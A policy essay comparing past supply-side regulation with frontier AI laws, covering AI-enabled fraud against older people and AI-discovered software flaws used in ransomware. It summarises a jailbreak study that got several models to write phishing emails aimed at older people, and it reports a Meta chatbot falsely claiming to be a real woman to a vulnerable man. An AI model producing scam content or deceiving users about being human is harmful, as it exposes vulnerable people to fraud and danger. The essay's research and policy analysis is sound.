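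The three economists therefore studied more typical rules. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine ingredients, for example by limiting how much each customer could buy. Because the states acted at different times, the economists could compare those that had a law with those that did not yet have one. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the price did not rise, and drug tests at workplaces and hospitals showed no significant change in use. Users apparently got the drug from outside their states, and imports from Mexico increased at around the same time. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about making the medicines available only by prescription.

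These laws failed to reduce drug use, but they did reduce the number of methamphetamine laboratories. Dobkin and colleagues count that as a success in itself, because the laboratories are hazardous and produce toxic waste.

### OxyContin and heroin

Overdose deaths from prescription painkillers in the United States nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. People who misused OxyContin, one of these painkillers, often crushed the pills for a faster effect. In 2010 its manufacturer replaced it with a version that was harder to crush. Heroin and other opioids remained available, and the new pill did not treat addiction.

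The new version of OxyContin reached the whole country at once, so nobody could compare states that had it with states that did not. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been most common, and began to rise immediately after the change. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the growth in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pill.

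This design addresses the most obvious objection, that heroin was spreading anyway. If heroin had been spreading for unrelated reasons, we would have little reason to expect deaths to rise fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. The design is less able to rule out that those states differed in some other way that began to matter at about the same time.

Alpert and colleagues found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in the states most affected, possibly because some users switched to even more dangerous drugs such as fentanyl. Such a comparison may miss some of the benefit, because some people who would have started by misusing the old pill may never have become addicted, and their survival would show up only years later, if at all.

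In an American Economic Association summary of the research, Alpert suggested that treating addiction might work better than disrupting the supply of one drug. That is a good reason to pay for treatment but a weaker reason to keep an easily misused pill on sale, since a country can change the pill and treat addiction at the same time.

### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, according to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. It gave developing countries more time and did not require a phaseout of several other chemicals that destroy ozone.

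A critic who judged the 1987 Montreal Protocol by the problem it left unsolved would have called it a failure. According to projections published by NOAA, the US government's oceanic and atmospheric agency, the treaty's original terms would have achieved little. Even under the stricter terms that governments agreed in London in 1990, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept growing, though more slowly. Projected levels first fell under the terms agreed in Copenhagen in 1992.

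Yet governments kept strengthening the Montreal Protocol. The terms agreed in London required developed countries to stop using CFCs by 2000, and those agreed in Copenhagen brought the deadlines forward. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* counts five chemicals under the original treaty and 96 by 2008. The EPA expects the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of this century.

CFC production could have moved to countries that had not signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty discouraged this by restricting trade in CFCs with those countries, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries also received extra time and money to comply. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

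Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which still damage the ozone layer, though less. The parties to the Montreal Protocol treated HCFCs as a temporary solution and later agreed to phase them out too.

The contribution of the treaty's weak first version is harder to measure because researchers cannot observe what would have happened if governments had waited for a complete ban. NOAA also notes that after 1987 the science became more certain and substitutes became available. These developments might have produced a strict treaty even without a weak one first. But governments that already had a treaty and met regularly to review it were able to act on the new evidence within three years.

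### Who switches, and to what

The first three cases suggest that leakage depends on how many people switch and how harmful the new route is compared with the old one.

leakage = share who switch × (harm by the new route ÷ harm by the old route)

If 40% of people switch to something half as dangerous, the rule loses 20% of its benefit. If the substitute is three times as dangerous, the rule loses 120% of its benefit and does more harm than good, even if it costs nothing.

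In England and Wales, relatively few people seem to have switched to another method of suicide after the gas supply changed. After OxyContin was reformulated, people already dependent on it had a strong reason to find another opioid, and the ones they found were often deadlier. Methamphetamine producers switched suppliers and went on making the same drug, so the harm per dose was much the same, and leakage approached 100% once they had found enough ingredients.

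In several of these cases, an official who tracked only the restricted method or source would have been too optimistic. Dutch gas suicides almost disappeared while total suicides rose, and methamphetamine laboratories closed while people kept using the drug. Similarly, if incidents involving the largest developers' models became rarer after SB 53, we would still need to know whether incidents involving other models had become more common.

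A frontier AI law is most like Britain's removal of carbon monoxide from its gas when the danger comes from people who are not very determined. If a developer makes its chatbot refuse to help with weapons, every customer gets the safer version, and someone acting on an angry impulse may give up. But removing carbon monoxide was bound to make gas less poisonous, whereas a safety plan that a developer writes for itself may not make its model any safer.

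A group that has spent months planning an attack is more like a methamphetamine producer, because it knows what it needs and will look for another source. Frontier developers, like the ephedrine suppliers, are few and easy to find, and they are harder to replace because training a frontier model costs far more than shipping tablets. But methamphetamine producers use up ephedrine and have to buy more, while anyone who has an equally helpful open-weight model can keep using and copying it. Cutting off other sources would therefore not create even a temporary shortage.

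State laws on cold medicines did not reduce drug use because methamphetamine could come in from outside. A law like California's SB 53 can still be useful without a national one, because it applies to companies that sell their models everywhere. If it makes a model safer, people in Ohio benefit too. It shares the drug laws' weakness only insofar as the danger comes from developers it doesn't reach.

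OxyContin is the most worrying comparison. A company that runs its own model can notice a dangerous request, investigate the customer and alert the police. If the model's refusal leads the customer to download another one, the company loses that chance. This could make the substitute more dangerous than the original, but the models people can download have usually been less capable than the best ones, which probably makes them less dangerous. It isn't clear which effect matters more, and the answer could change as open-weight models improve.

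### When a first step leads to another

Governments repeatedly tightened both the ozone treaty and the methamphetamine rules, with very different results. The treaty's parties restricted trade with countries outside it early, before much production could move there. Congress mostly closed gaps that producers were already using, and left new ones. In both 1996 and 2000, it tightened the rules but exempted tablets in blister packs, and producers turned to the medicines that remained exempt.

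The two policies also regulated different kinds of producers. CFC manufacturers were legitimate companies that had factories inspectors could visit and could earn money from the replacements. Methamphetamine producers were already breaking the law and had no legal alternative to sell. Frontier developers are much more like the CFC manufacturers, so a legislature that finds a gap in their duties has some hope of closing it. The criminals who misuse their models are more like the methamphetamine producers.

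Frontier AI laws have begun to grow stricter, as the ozone treaty did. Illinois added the independent audit that California had dropped, and Newsom has since recommended one for California. This is some evidence that legislators remain willing to act after a modest law passes, but only weak evidence that the modest law caused the later steps, because new AI incidents could have prompted them. The evidence that SB 53 is meant to produce could make further steps easier if legislators learn from it which precautions fail, much as better science helped the ozone negotiators.

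The comparison with the ozone treaty is weakest on substitutes and international reach. Countries could give up CFCs because other chemicals did nearly the same job. Developers required by law to hold back their most capable models would have nothing equivalent to sell. The American frontier AI laws also contain nothing like the treaty's trade restrictions or its fund for poorer countries. A duty to publish may work without either, but limits on training would probably need something similar, because companies have more reason to escape them by moving abroad.

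## Fraud against older people

Fraud against older people would continue under any frontier AI law, and it does great harm. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The average loss was $38,500 per complaint, and 12,444 people lost more than $100,000. How far a frontier AI law could reduce these losses depends on how much AI contributes to them and how easily scammers could manage without the models the law covers.

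### How the fraud works

Older people lost $3.5 billion to investment fraud, more than to any other type of fraud. The criminals find victims, gain their trust, get them to send money, and then launder it.

Scammers can find victims by sending texts at random, advertising on social media or buying personal data. Epsilon, a company that sold such data, agreed to pay victims $127.5 million after it supplied scammers with lists of vulnerable older Americans, according to *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony to the US Senate's Committee on Aging. Winters directs AI and privacy policy at the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. AI can help scammers find victims by producing advertisements and gathering what people have posted about themselves, but a list of names and ages is useful without AI.

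AI probably helps scammers most in gaining their victims' trust. In a typical cryptocurrency scam, they make contact through a text, an advertisement or a dating app, move the conversation to a private messaging service, and introduce the victim to a group of supposed investors. AI can write fluent messages in the victim's language, create photographs of a person who doesn't exist, and keep many conversations going at once.

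AI can also imitate people the victim knows or recognizes. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes two victims, both 82. Steve Beauchamp lost more than $690,000 after he saw a fake video of Elon Musk promoting an investment. Sharon Brightwell got a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, crying after a car accident, and gave a courier more than $15,000 in cash for bail.

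Next the criminals get the money. AI can forge a bank statement or a legal notice, but somebody still has to hand over the money. In an investment scam, a fake trading website shows the victim large profits to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the profits, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Other scammers send couriers to collect cash or gold, or direct the victim to a machine that turns cash into cryptocurrency. People aged 60 and over accounted for two-thirds of the $389 million that victims reported losing through these machines.

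AI seems to matter least for laundering. Criminals often pass money through the account of a "money mule", who may be another victim. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email, seemingly from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI got the receiving account frozen and found that its owner had also been scammed and told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank alerted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

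### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI published figures on AI for the first time in this report:

| Reported in 2025 | All complaints | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 201,266 |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $7.7 billion |
| AI-related complaints | 22,364 | 3,143 |
| AI-related losses | $893 million | $352 million |
| AI share of complaints | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| AI share of losses | 4.3% | 4.5% |

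The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI, so the count depends largely on what victims notice. Someone who exchanged messages with a financial adviser for two months usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote them. Complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims didn't realize AI was involved. The true share is probably higher than 4.5%, though nobody knows by how much.

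Other errors inflate the figure. Winters notes that many investment scams promise that an AI system will trade for the victim. A complaint that repeated this promise would count as AI-related even if the criminals had used no AI. And many scams that do use AI would have gone ahead without it, perhaps with clumsier messages. So the $352 million doesn't measure how much AI added to older people's losses, and the FBI's data aren't enough to estimate it.

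Most victims never report a scam. According to the Senate Aging Committee, older adults reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which keeps a separate database, estimated that they may have lost as much as $81.5 billion. Fraud is therefore a much bigger problem than the official totals suggest, but AI's share of it changes only if victims of AI scams are more or less likely than other victims to report them.

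Winters argues that losses "exploded" once generative AI became widely available, and compares AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning. The totals he cites better fit a problem that was already growing than one that AI accelerated. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 97% between 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, then by 81% over the next two years and 67% over the two after that. AI may have kept the growth from slowing further, but the totals alone don't show that it sped the growth up.

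Older people's losses rose unusually fast in 2025, while everyone else's rose by only about 12%. But AI's share of losses was nearly the same for older people as for all victims, so the complaints give little reason to think that AI explains the difference. More than half of the increase for older people came from investment fraud, where their reported losses nearly doubled.

### Experiments with AI-written scams

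Researchers have tested whether AI can write messages that fool people, which is easier to measure than AI's effect on national fraud losses. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports two experiments on phishing, which means using deceptive messages to get money or personal information.

Researchers first sent each of six AI models 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people. Some requests were blunt, and others offered an excuse. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained a scam. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. The other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request.

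In the second experiment, 108 older volunteers from two organizations in California each received between one and three emails written by AI models, 268 in total. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

Someone who clicks on a link has not yet lost money. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious. More importantly, Heiding and Lermen sent no emails written by people, so their result shows that AI-written scams can fool some older people, but not that they work better than scams written by people.

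An earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), did make this comparison. Emails that an AI system produced without help had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group of emails. When a person could correct the AI system's work, the rate was 56%. These rates are not comparable with the 11% in California, because the emails and the recipients were different.

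If that holds for real scams, AI's main advantage to criminals is that it's cheap. A skilled swindler could always write a convincing letter to one widow, but not to 10,000. Winters cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that AI will cut the cost of running a scam by 90% or more over the next few years. INTERPOL estimates that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, according to *Criminals Are Targeting Families with AI*, an opinion article in The Western Journal. INTERPOL's figure may exaggerate AI's effect, because the best-organized gangs would probably make more money even without AI and may be the first to adopt new tools.

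The 2024 result is also evidence that scammers don't need the latest models. Systems from two years ago matched human experts at writing deceptive emails, and people can now download models that are very likely at least as good.

### Stopping the payment

One of the Californians who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

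Banks can sometimes stop a scam without knowing who wrote the messages or how. The receiving bank may notice that an account that normally gets a monthly pension has received $200,000, which is about to be sent abroad. The STOP Act (H.R. 9331) would make it easier for banks to briefly hold suspicious payments, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 51 to 0. Winters supports the bill but wants banks to decide by the end of the next business day. A longer hold would give banks more time to investigate but leave more honest customers waiting for money they need for rent or medical bills.

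The FBI's efforts give some idea of what fast action can achieve. In 2025 it asked banks to freeze payments in 642 cases involving victims aged 60 and over. These victims had reported losing $65.4 million, and the banks froze about half of it, $32.9 million. The frozen money equaled only 0.4% of all the losses older people reported. If the FBI had reached ten times as many victims with the same success, it would have frozen about $330 million, nearly as much as older people lost in all the scams they linked to AI. The success rate would probably fall as the program grew, because in the existing cases the victim likely reported the fraud quickly, while the money was still in a bank.

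Stopping a payment is harder when the victim still believes in the scam. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people who appear to be victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. That estimate depends on guesses about how much more they would have sent, but some cases are convincing. One man was about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement account, and a woman was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

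Cryptocurrency, which featured in more than half of older people's reported losses, limits what banks can do about fraud. A victim who transfers savings to her own account at a legitimate cryptocurrency exchange may look like any other investor to her bank. Once she sends the coins to a criminal, the bank can't recall them.

### Making banks repay victims

Americans who are tricked into transferring money to a criminal often have no way to get it back. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost.

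Reimbursement by itself moves the loss from the customer to the banks. In a cost-benefit analysis, the customer's gain and the banks' loss cancel out, and the criminal still has the money. Reimbursement is valuable partly because a bank can absorb a loss that would ruin a pensioner. It can also reduce fraud, because banks that have to pay for scams have a reason to prevent them. This includes the receiving bank, which might otherwise have little reason to care that one of its customers is a money mule. But customers who expect a refund may be less careful.

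The share of losses that banks repay shows how well the rule protects victims, but not whether it prevents fraud. To find that out, researchers would have to look at the total amount stolen, including by methods the rule doesn't cover, such as cryptocurrency. Winters regards reimbursement and payment holds as complementary, since holds can prevent a loss and reimbursement helps people after one.

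### Calls, advertisements and chatbots

Caller authentication addresses an earlier stage of the fraud. American telephone companies attach a digital signature to many calls to confirm that the caller is entitled to use the number on the screen. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank by displaying its number, but it does not confirm who is speaking. A criminal can still call from his own number and play a cloned voice. Caller authentication also does not affect the advertisements, texts and dating apps where many investment scams begin.

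Advertising may be a better place to intervene, because the platforms know who is paying them. Winters cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another advocacy group, that Facebook displayed advertisements from the 30 biggest Medicare scammers 215 million times in a year. Nearly three-quarters of those views were by people aged 65 or over, and Facebook's owner, Meta, earned an estimated $14.3 million from them. The SCAM Act (S. 3774), a bill from one Republican and one Democratic senator, is one proposal to make platforms do more about fraudulent advertising, such as by checking who their advertisers are. Winters isn't neutral, because his organization is suing Meta over scam advertisements.

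Some proposals are specifically about AI. Winters wants Congress to require companies to get a person's consent before letting anyone clone that person's voice. Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that most lacked basic safeguards such as checking for consent. The proposed CHATBOT Act (H.R. 7985) would ban chatbots from posing as licensed doctors, lawyers or financial professionals.

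The Senate Committee on Aging discussed these problems on July 29, 2026, at a hearing titled *The AI Deception Machine*. The witnesses included Winters, a fraud specialist from the American Bankers Association and Deborah Del Mastro, a victim of an AI-enabled scam. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, promoted his Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which would require companies to tell people when they are talking to AI. Winters called the bill "absolutely a positive step forward", according to *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*, published by Kelly's office.

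Disclosure would do little to stop criminals, who are unlikely to admit that the grandchild on the phone is a machine. It is better suited to companies' own products. Winters told the committee about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old with cognitive impairment from a stroke. A Meta chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address to visit. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. Nobody was trying to steal his money, and Meta could have made the chatbot disclose that it was an AI.

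None of these measures would end fraud. Winters told the committee that there was "no silver bullet" but that passing any one of about a dozen proposals would be better than doing nothing. Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them. Whether work on one kind of bill delays the other is a separate question.

### What a frontier AI law could add

Developers already act against some scammers. A company that runs its own model can look for suspicious activity, close the accounts responsible and warn others. Heiding and Lermen note that by late 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks of various kinds, and that Anthropic had described similar work.

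OpenAI's disclosures also show how scammers use its models. In February 2026, the company described a Cambodia-linked scam targeting men in Indonesia. According to The Western Journal, a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, then human operators took over, using AI to write and translate their messages. In July, OpenAI described another Cambodian network that had used ChatGPT to create fake personas, forged passports and investment confirmations.

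We can't tell from the number of networks how much fraud OpenAI prevented, because a gang whose accounts it closes may open new ones or use another company's model. Two of the six models in Heiding and Lermen's first experiment, from DeepSeek and Meta, are open-weight, so criminals can run them on their own computers without an account that a company could close. Criminals can also rent a chatbot. The Senate Aging Committee describes one, FraudGPT, that has no safeguards and is offered to criminals for $200 a month. Its sellers have an incentive to exaggerate what it can do, but a chatbot doesn't need to be very capable to write a plausible email.

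Voice cloning is even further outside the laws' scope, because scammers can get it from specialized companies whose models probably need far less computation than the laws' thresholds. Some gangs could also do without AI. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficking victims to run cryptocurrency scams. If these groups lost access to AI, they could go back to making people write all the messages.

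Scammers have so many substitutes for AI that much of the fraud a law blocked would probably continue by other means. Suppose that a law led developers to block a fifth of the AI-related fraud against older people, but scammers recovered three-quarters of that money by switching to other tools. On the FBI's figures, older people would lose about $18 million less a year, or 0.2% of the total. If AI's true share of the losses were ten times what victims reported, the saving would be about $180 million, or 2.3%. That would be well worth having if the law cost little, but nearly 98% of the losses would remain.

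The present laws are unlikely to achieve even that, because they don't cover ordinary scams. They might help indirectly if a company's systems for detecting people seeking help with weapons also made scammers easier to detect. That would be a real benefit, but legislators have little basis for promising it to older voters.

As a more direct approach, Heiding and Lermen suggest that governments consider making AI companies monitor and disrupt misuse, and possibly making them liable when poor safeguards lead to losses. Their first experiment gives this some support, because the large differences between models suggest that companies with weaker safeguards could do better. Such a duty would still miss criminals who run their own models. Liability would also be hard to prove, since a victim who can't tell whether AI wrote the messages would have even more trouble showing whose AI it was.

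## Ransomware and software flaws found by AI

Almost any chatbot can write the convincing message a scammer needs, but a ransomware gang has to break into a computer system, and some of the ways in are very hard to find. In 2026 the most capable AI models became good at finding them. Frontier AI laws still don't cover an ordinary ransomware attack, but they require developers to assess some of the abilities that such an attack can use.

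### How the trade works

Ransomware gangs divide the work. Access sellers obtain a way into an organization, often an employee's password, and sell it. Operators maintain the malicious software and a website for publishing stolen data. Affiliates use the software to attack victims and share the proceeds with the operators. Victims who pay to unlock their files or keep stolen data private usually do so in cryptocurrency.

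This arrangement lets the core of a gang stay small. The security company Check Point analyzed leaked chats from The Gentlemen, the second most active gang in the spring of 2026, and found about nine operators at its center. According to @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026), the gang's administrator used AI coding tools, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, to build its control panel in about three days. There was no confirmed evidence that AI had carried out an attack by itself.

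Good backups let a victim restore locked files but don't stop criminals from publishing stolen ones. S-RM, a consultancy that responds to attacks, found that 69% of victims in 2025 were mostly able to restore their systems, but criminals had stolen data in 80% of cases, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Paying the criminals does not guarantee that stolen data stays private either. After an attack on the company Klue in June 2026, a payment was supposed to ensure that the criminals deleted the data, but a second gang turned out to have kept it, LeMagIT's *Ransomware* (2026) reports.

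### Attacks and payments

Nobody has a complete count of ransomware attacks. Security companies mostly count the victims that gangs name on the gangs' own websites. Gangs can lie, and a victim who pays quickly may never be listed. A rise in the count can therefore mean more attacks or fewer payments.

The consultancy NCC Group counted 1,073 ransomware attacks in August 2026, the most in any month of the year to that point (Palmer, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*, 2026). It had counted 583 in November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *NCC Group report finds ransomware activity plateaued in November as tactics evolve*, 2025). Other companies also found increases, but much smaller ones. Check Point counted 2,139 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. Bitdefender counted 4,641 in the first half, only 6% more, based on figures in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer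 im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

Known ransom payments totaled more than $820 million worldwide in 2025, according to Check Point. That figure comes from public records of cryptocurrency transactions, so it misses payments that nobody has linked to a gang. It also leaves out repairs and lost business, which can cost a victim much more than the ransom.

Check Point says the share of victims who pay has fallen from 85% in 2019 to about 23%. S-RM reports a similar share for 2025, 24%, but that was up from 14% the year before. Firms like S-RM see mainly their own clients, which may explain the different trends. A few large payments can also distort the averages. Among cases handled by Coveware, which helps victims deal with gangs, the average payment nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. LeMagIT attributes this to one gang that extorted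 large sums from law firms.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language from the 1990s, runs about 70% of the world's websites. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found two flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI had paid for, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the same flaws a few weeks later, also with AI. Wiz said that the flaws had been there for decades, but that proving an attacker could use them took a chain of steps close to the limit of human ability. It said frontier models "substantially reduced that barrier", as quoted in Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

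PHP's developers prepared a fix in secret, but on October 20 Calif accidentally published a video demonstrating the attack, and the developers rushed the fix out the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to find the flaw, and AI can help them do it. The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took websites offline to avoid an attack before they had installed the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune's *Government websites in Europe, elsewhere go dark after AI-discovered flaw*. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw thousands of attempted attacks before the announcement and millions soon after it, its chief executive said in The Journal's *Websites around the world go dark after critical security flaws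 exposed*.

Experts had predicted that criminals would break into every vulnerable server. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that two weeks later, attempts were widespread but confirmed break-ins were rare, because an attack that works on one server usually fails on the next. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* notes that the security company Sophos withdrew its report of a successful attack. In the largest confirmed case, intruders broke into 25 servers in four countries. Their tools included Anthropic's Claude Code and open-weight models, but investigators could not tell what part AI had played, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*.

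That spring, criminals had already used a different flaw, in the web server management program cPanel, to install ransomware that locked files on thousands of machines. Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found traces of the ransomware on 8,859 servers and identified 7,135 of them as running cPanel or a companion program. If AI keeps uncovering serious flaws in common software, gangs will have more such opportunities until the owners of affected machines install the fixes.

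*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by November 13, over twice the total for 2025. But many of these may be of little use to criminals. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, told Reuters that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and difficult to exploit (The Indian Express, *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expected a couple of frightening years, followed by safer software.

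### Whether AI is making attacks worse

In November, Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to attacks, sell security technology or insure against hacking. Most reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, and many reported increases of 30% to 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The Israeli firm Sygnia said that on October 29 alone it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. One American company agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity.

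Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, took nearly the opposite view at a conference in Dublin on November 11. She called the claim that AI makes attackers better "marketing nonsense", according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't run. One gang that used to send sophisticated fraudulent emails started sending worse ones after it adopted AI, sometimes with nothing in the body. An AI-written attack on a web browser was so clumsy that defenders could easily spot it.

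Both accounts could be right, because Larson was mainly describing the quality of attacks and Reuters was counting them. If AI halved the success rate of each attempt but let a gang make ten times as many, the gang would break into five times as many victims' systems. The security company Rapid7 reported something like this to Reuters, saying its incidents were up 41% on the previous October but the number of severe ones had not risen. Two other security companies, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase.

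Some of Reuters' figures probably exaggerate the rise. Wiz reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and the consultancy GuidePoint reported five times as many calls from regular customers. But some requests don't involve a breach, and the PHP scare must have led many companies to ask for a check. A victim that Sygnia turned away would also have called other firms, so the same attack could be counted by several of them. This double counting gets worse as responders get busier and turn away more victims.

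Some hackers also struggle to make money after breaking in. Lawfare describes one who used AI to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and another in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies. It contrasts them with DragonForce and FulcrumSec, groups that have a record of stealing data and sometimes getting paid. Ransom payments may rise much less than intrusions if AI mainly helps beginners break in, but the two could rise together if it helps experienced gangs.

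Insurers could provide better evidence than incident responders. They know how many customers they have, and each attack normally produces one claim, so they can calculate claims per thousand customers and the average loss. If claims rose but the average loss fell, Larson would be right about quality and the responders about volume. If total losses stayed flat, the alarm in October would look exaggerated.

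Even a clear rise in losses would not show that AI caused it. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike observed 89% more attacks using AI in a year, but some of those attacks would have happened without AI. Researchers could compare break-ins through newly discovered software flaws with break-ins through stolen passwords. If models' ability to find flaws were driving the increase, break-ins through new flaws should have grown faster than those through stolen passwords since the spring, when that ability improved greatly. Researchers used similar reasoning to connect OxyContin's new formula with heroin deaths. The comparison would test only part of the claim, because it would miss any help that AI gives with stealing passwords.

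### Laws and police action against ransomware

Governments can require organizations to install fixes. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies until October 29 to protect themselves against the PHP flaws. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that around that time Censys could see 11.2 million PHP services with the fix and 32.5 million without it. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that about 29 million were still vulnerable in early November. Most of these servers presumably belonged to organizations that CISA's order didn't cover, so the figures show how slowly people patch when nobody makes them. To learn how well the order worked, researchers would have to compare federal servers with similar private ones.

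Faster patching has drawbacks. Hendrix and Faler cite reports that hasty patches may have caused outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) argues that an organization that takes 48 hours to patch may already be too late. Patching also does not stop criminals from logging in with stolen passwords, which Coveware's cases suggest is increasingly common. Some gangs phone employees and trick them into giving access, and a few have sent people posing as computer technicians to offices.

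Incident reporting works more slowly. A 2022 US law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. A report can help warn other organizations and trace the money, though it can't undo the attack. Reporting would also give researchers a better count of attacks than they can get from the victims' names on criminals' websites.

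A ban on ransom payments is meant to make attacks unprofitable. Florida and North Carolina already forbid their public agencies to pay. The evidence from voluntary refusals is discouraging, because the number of victims gangs name publicly has kept rising even though far fewer victims pay than in 2019. At Check Point's rates, a gang needed about 118 victims to get 100 payments in 2019 and would need about 435 now. Some gangs may have responded by attacking more organizations. Part of the rise could also come from how victims are counted, since those who refuse to pay are more likely to appear on a gang's website. A complete ban might work better than a partial fall in payments because gangs could expect little money, but a hospital without usable backups would have to choose between breaking the law and turning patients away.

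Sanctions are a narrower ban, making it illegal to pay particular people or groups. DLA Piper lists the risk of violating them among the things victims consider before paying. A gang can try to avoid sanctions by changing its name, and its victims may not know whom they are paying.

Police can also shut a gang down. In February 2024, British, American and other police forces seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active gang. LockBit had carried out 26.7% of the 847 ransomware attacks recorded in Europe in 2023, according to TicTac Cyber Security's *Europe Ransomware Attacks Up 29%, TicTac Research Finds* (2026). By 2025 LockBit had nearly disappeared, but the number of attacks recorded in Europe had doubled to 1,723. In 2026 LockBit was back among the five most active gangs.

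The police operation may still have prevented attacks. Gangs other than LockBit carried out roughly 1,100 more attacks in 2025 than in 2023, an increase about five times LockBit's total before the raid. Even if every LockBit affiliate had joined another gang and kept working at the same pace, that would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Something else must have caused most of the rise, as with suicides in the Netherlands after the change in household gas, and we can't tell from the total how much higher it would have been without the raid.

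### Where frontier AI laws reach ransomware

A model that can find an unknown flaw in PHP can help a saboteur, a spy or a ransomware gang. A developer that tests its model for large-scale cyberattacks will therefore learn something about how useful it is to ransomware gangs, whether or not the law mentions ransomware. Safeguards against large-scale attacks also apply to ransomware, because a model that refuses to write an attack on a web server will refuse whether the user wants to black out a city or extort a small business.

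Hacktron's tests suggest that such refusals could matter. Frontier models adapted the PHP attack to new servers within hours, but the open-weight models that Hacktron tried could not. This is one test by a company that sells security services. If the result holds more widely, a gang that cannot get this help from frontier models loses a valuable tool, at least until open-weight models can do the same work.

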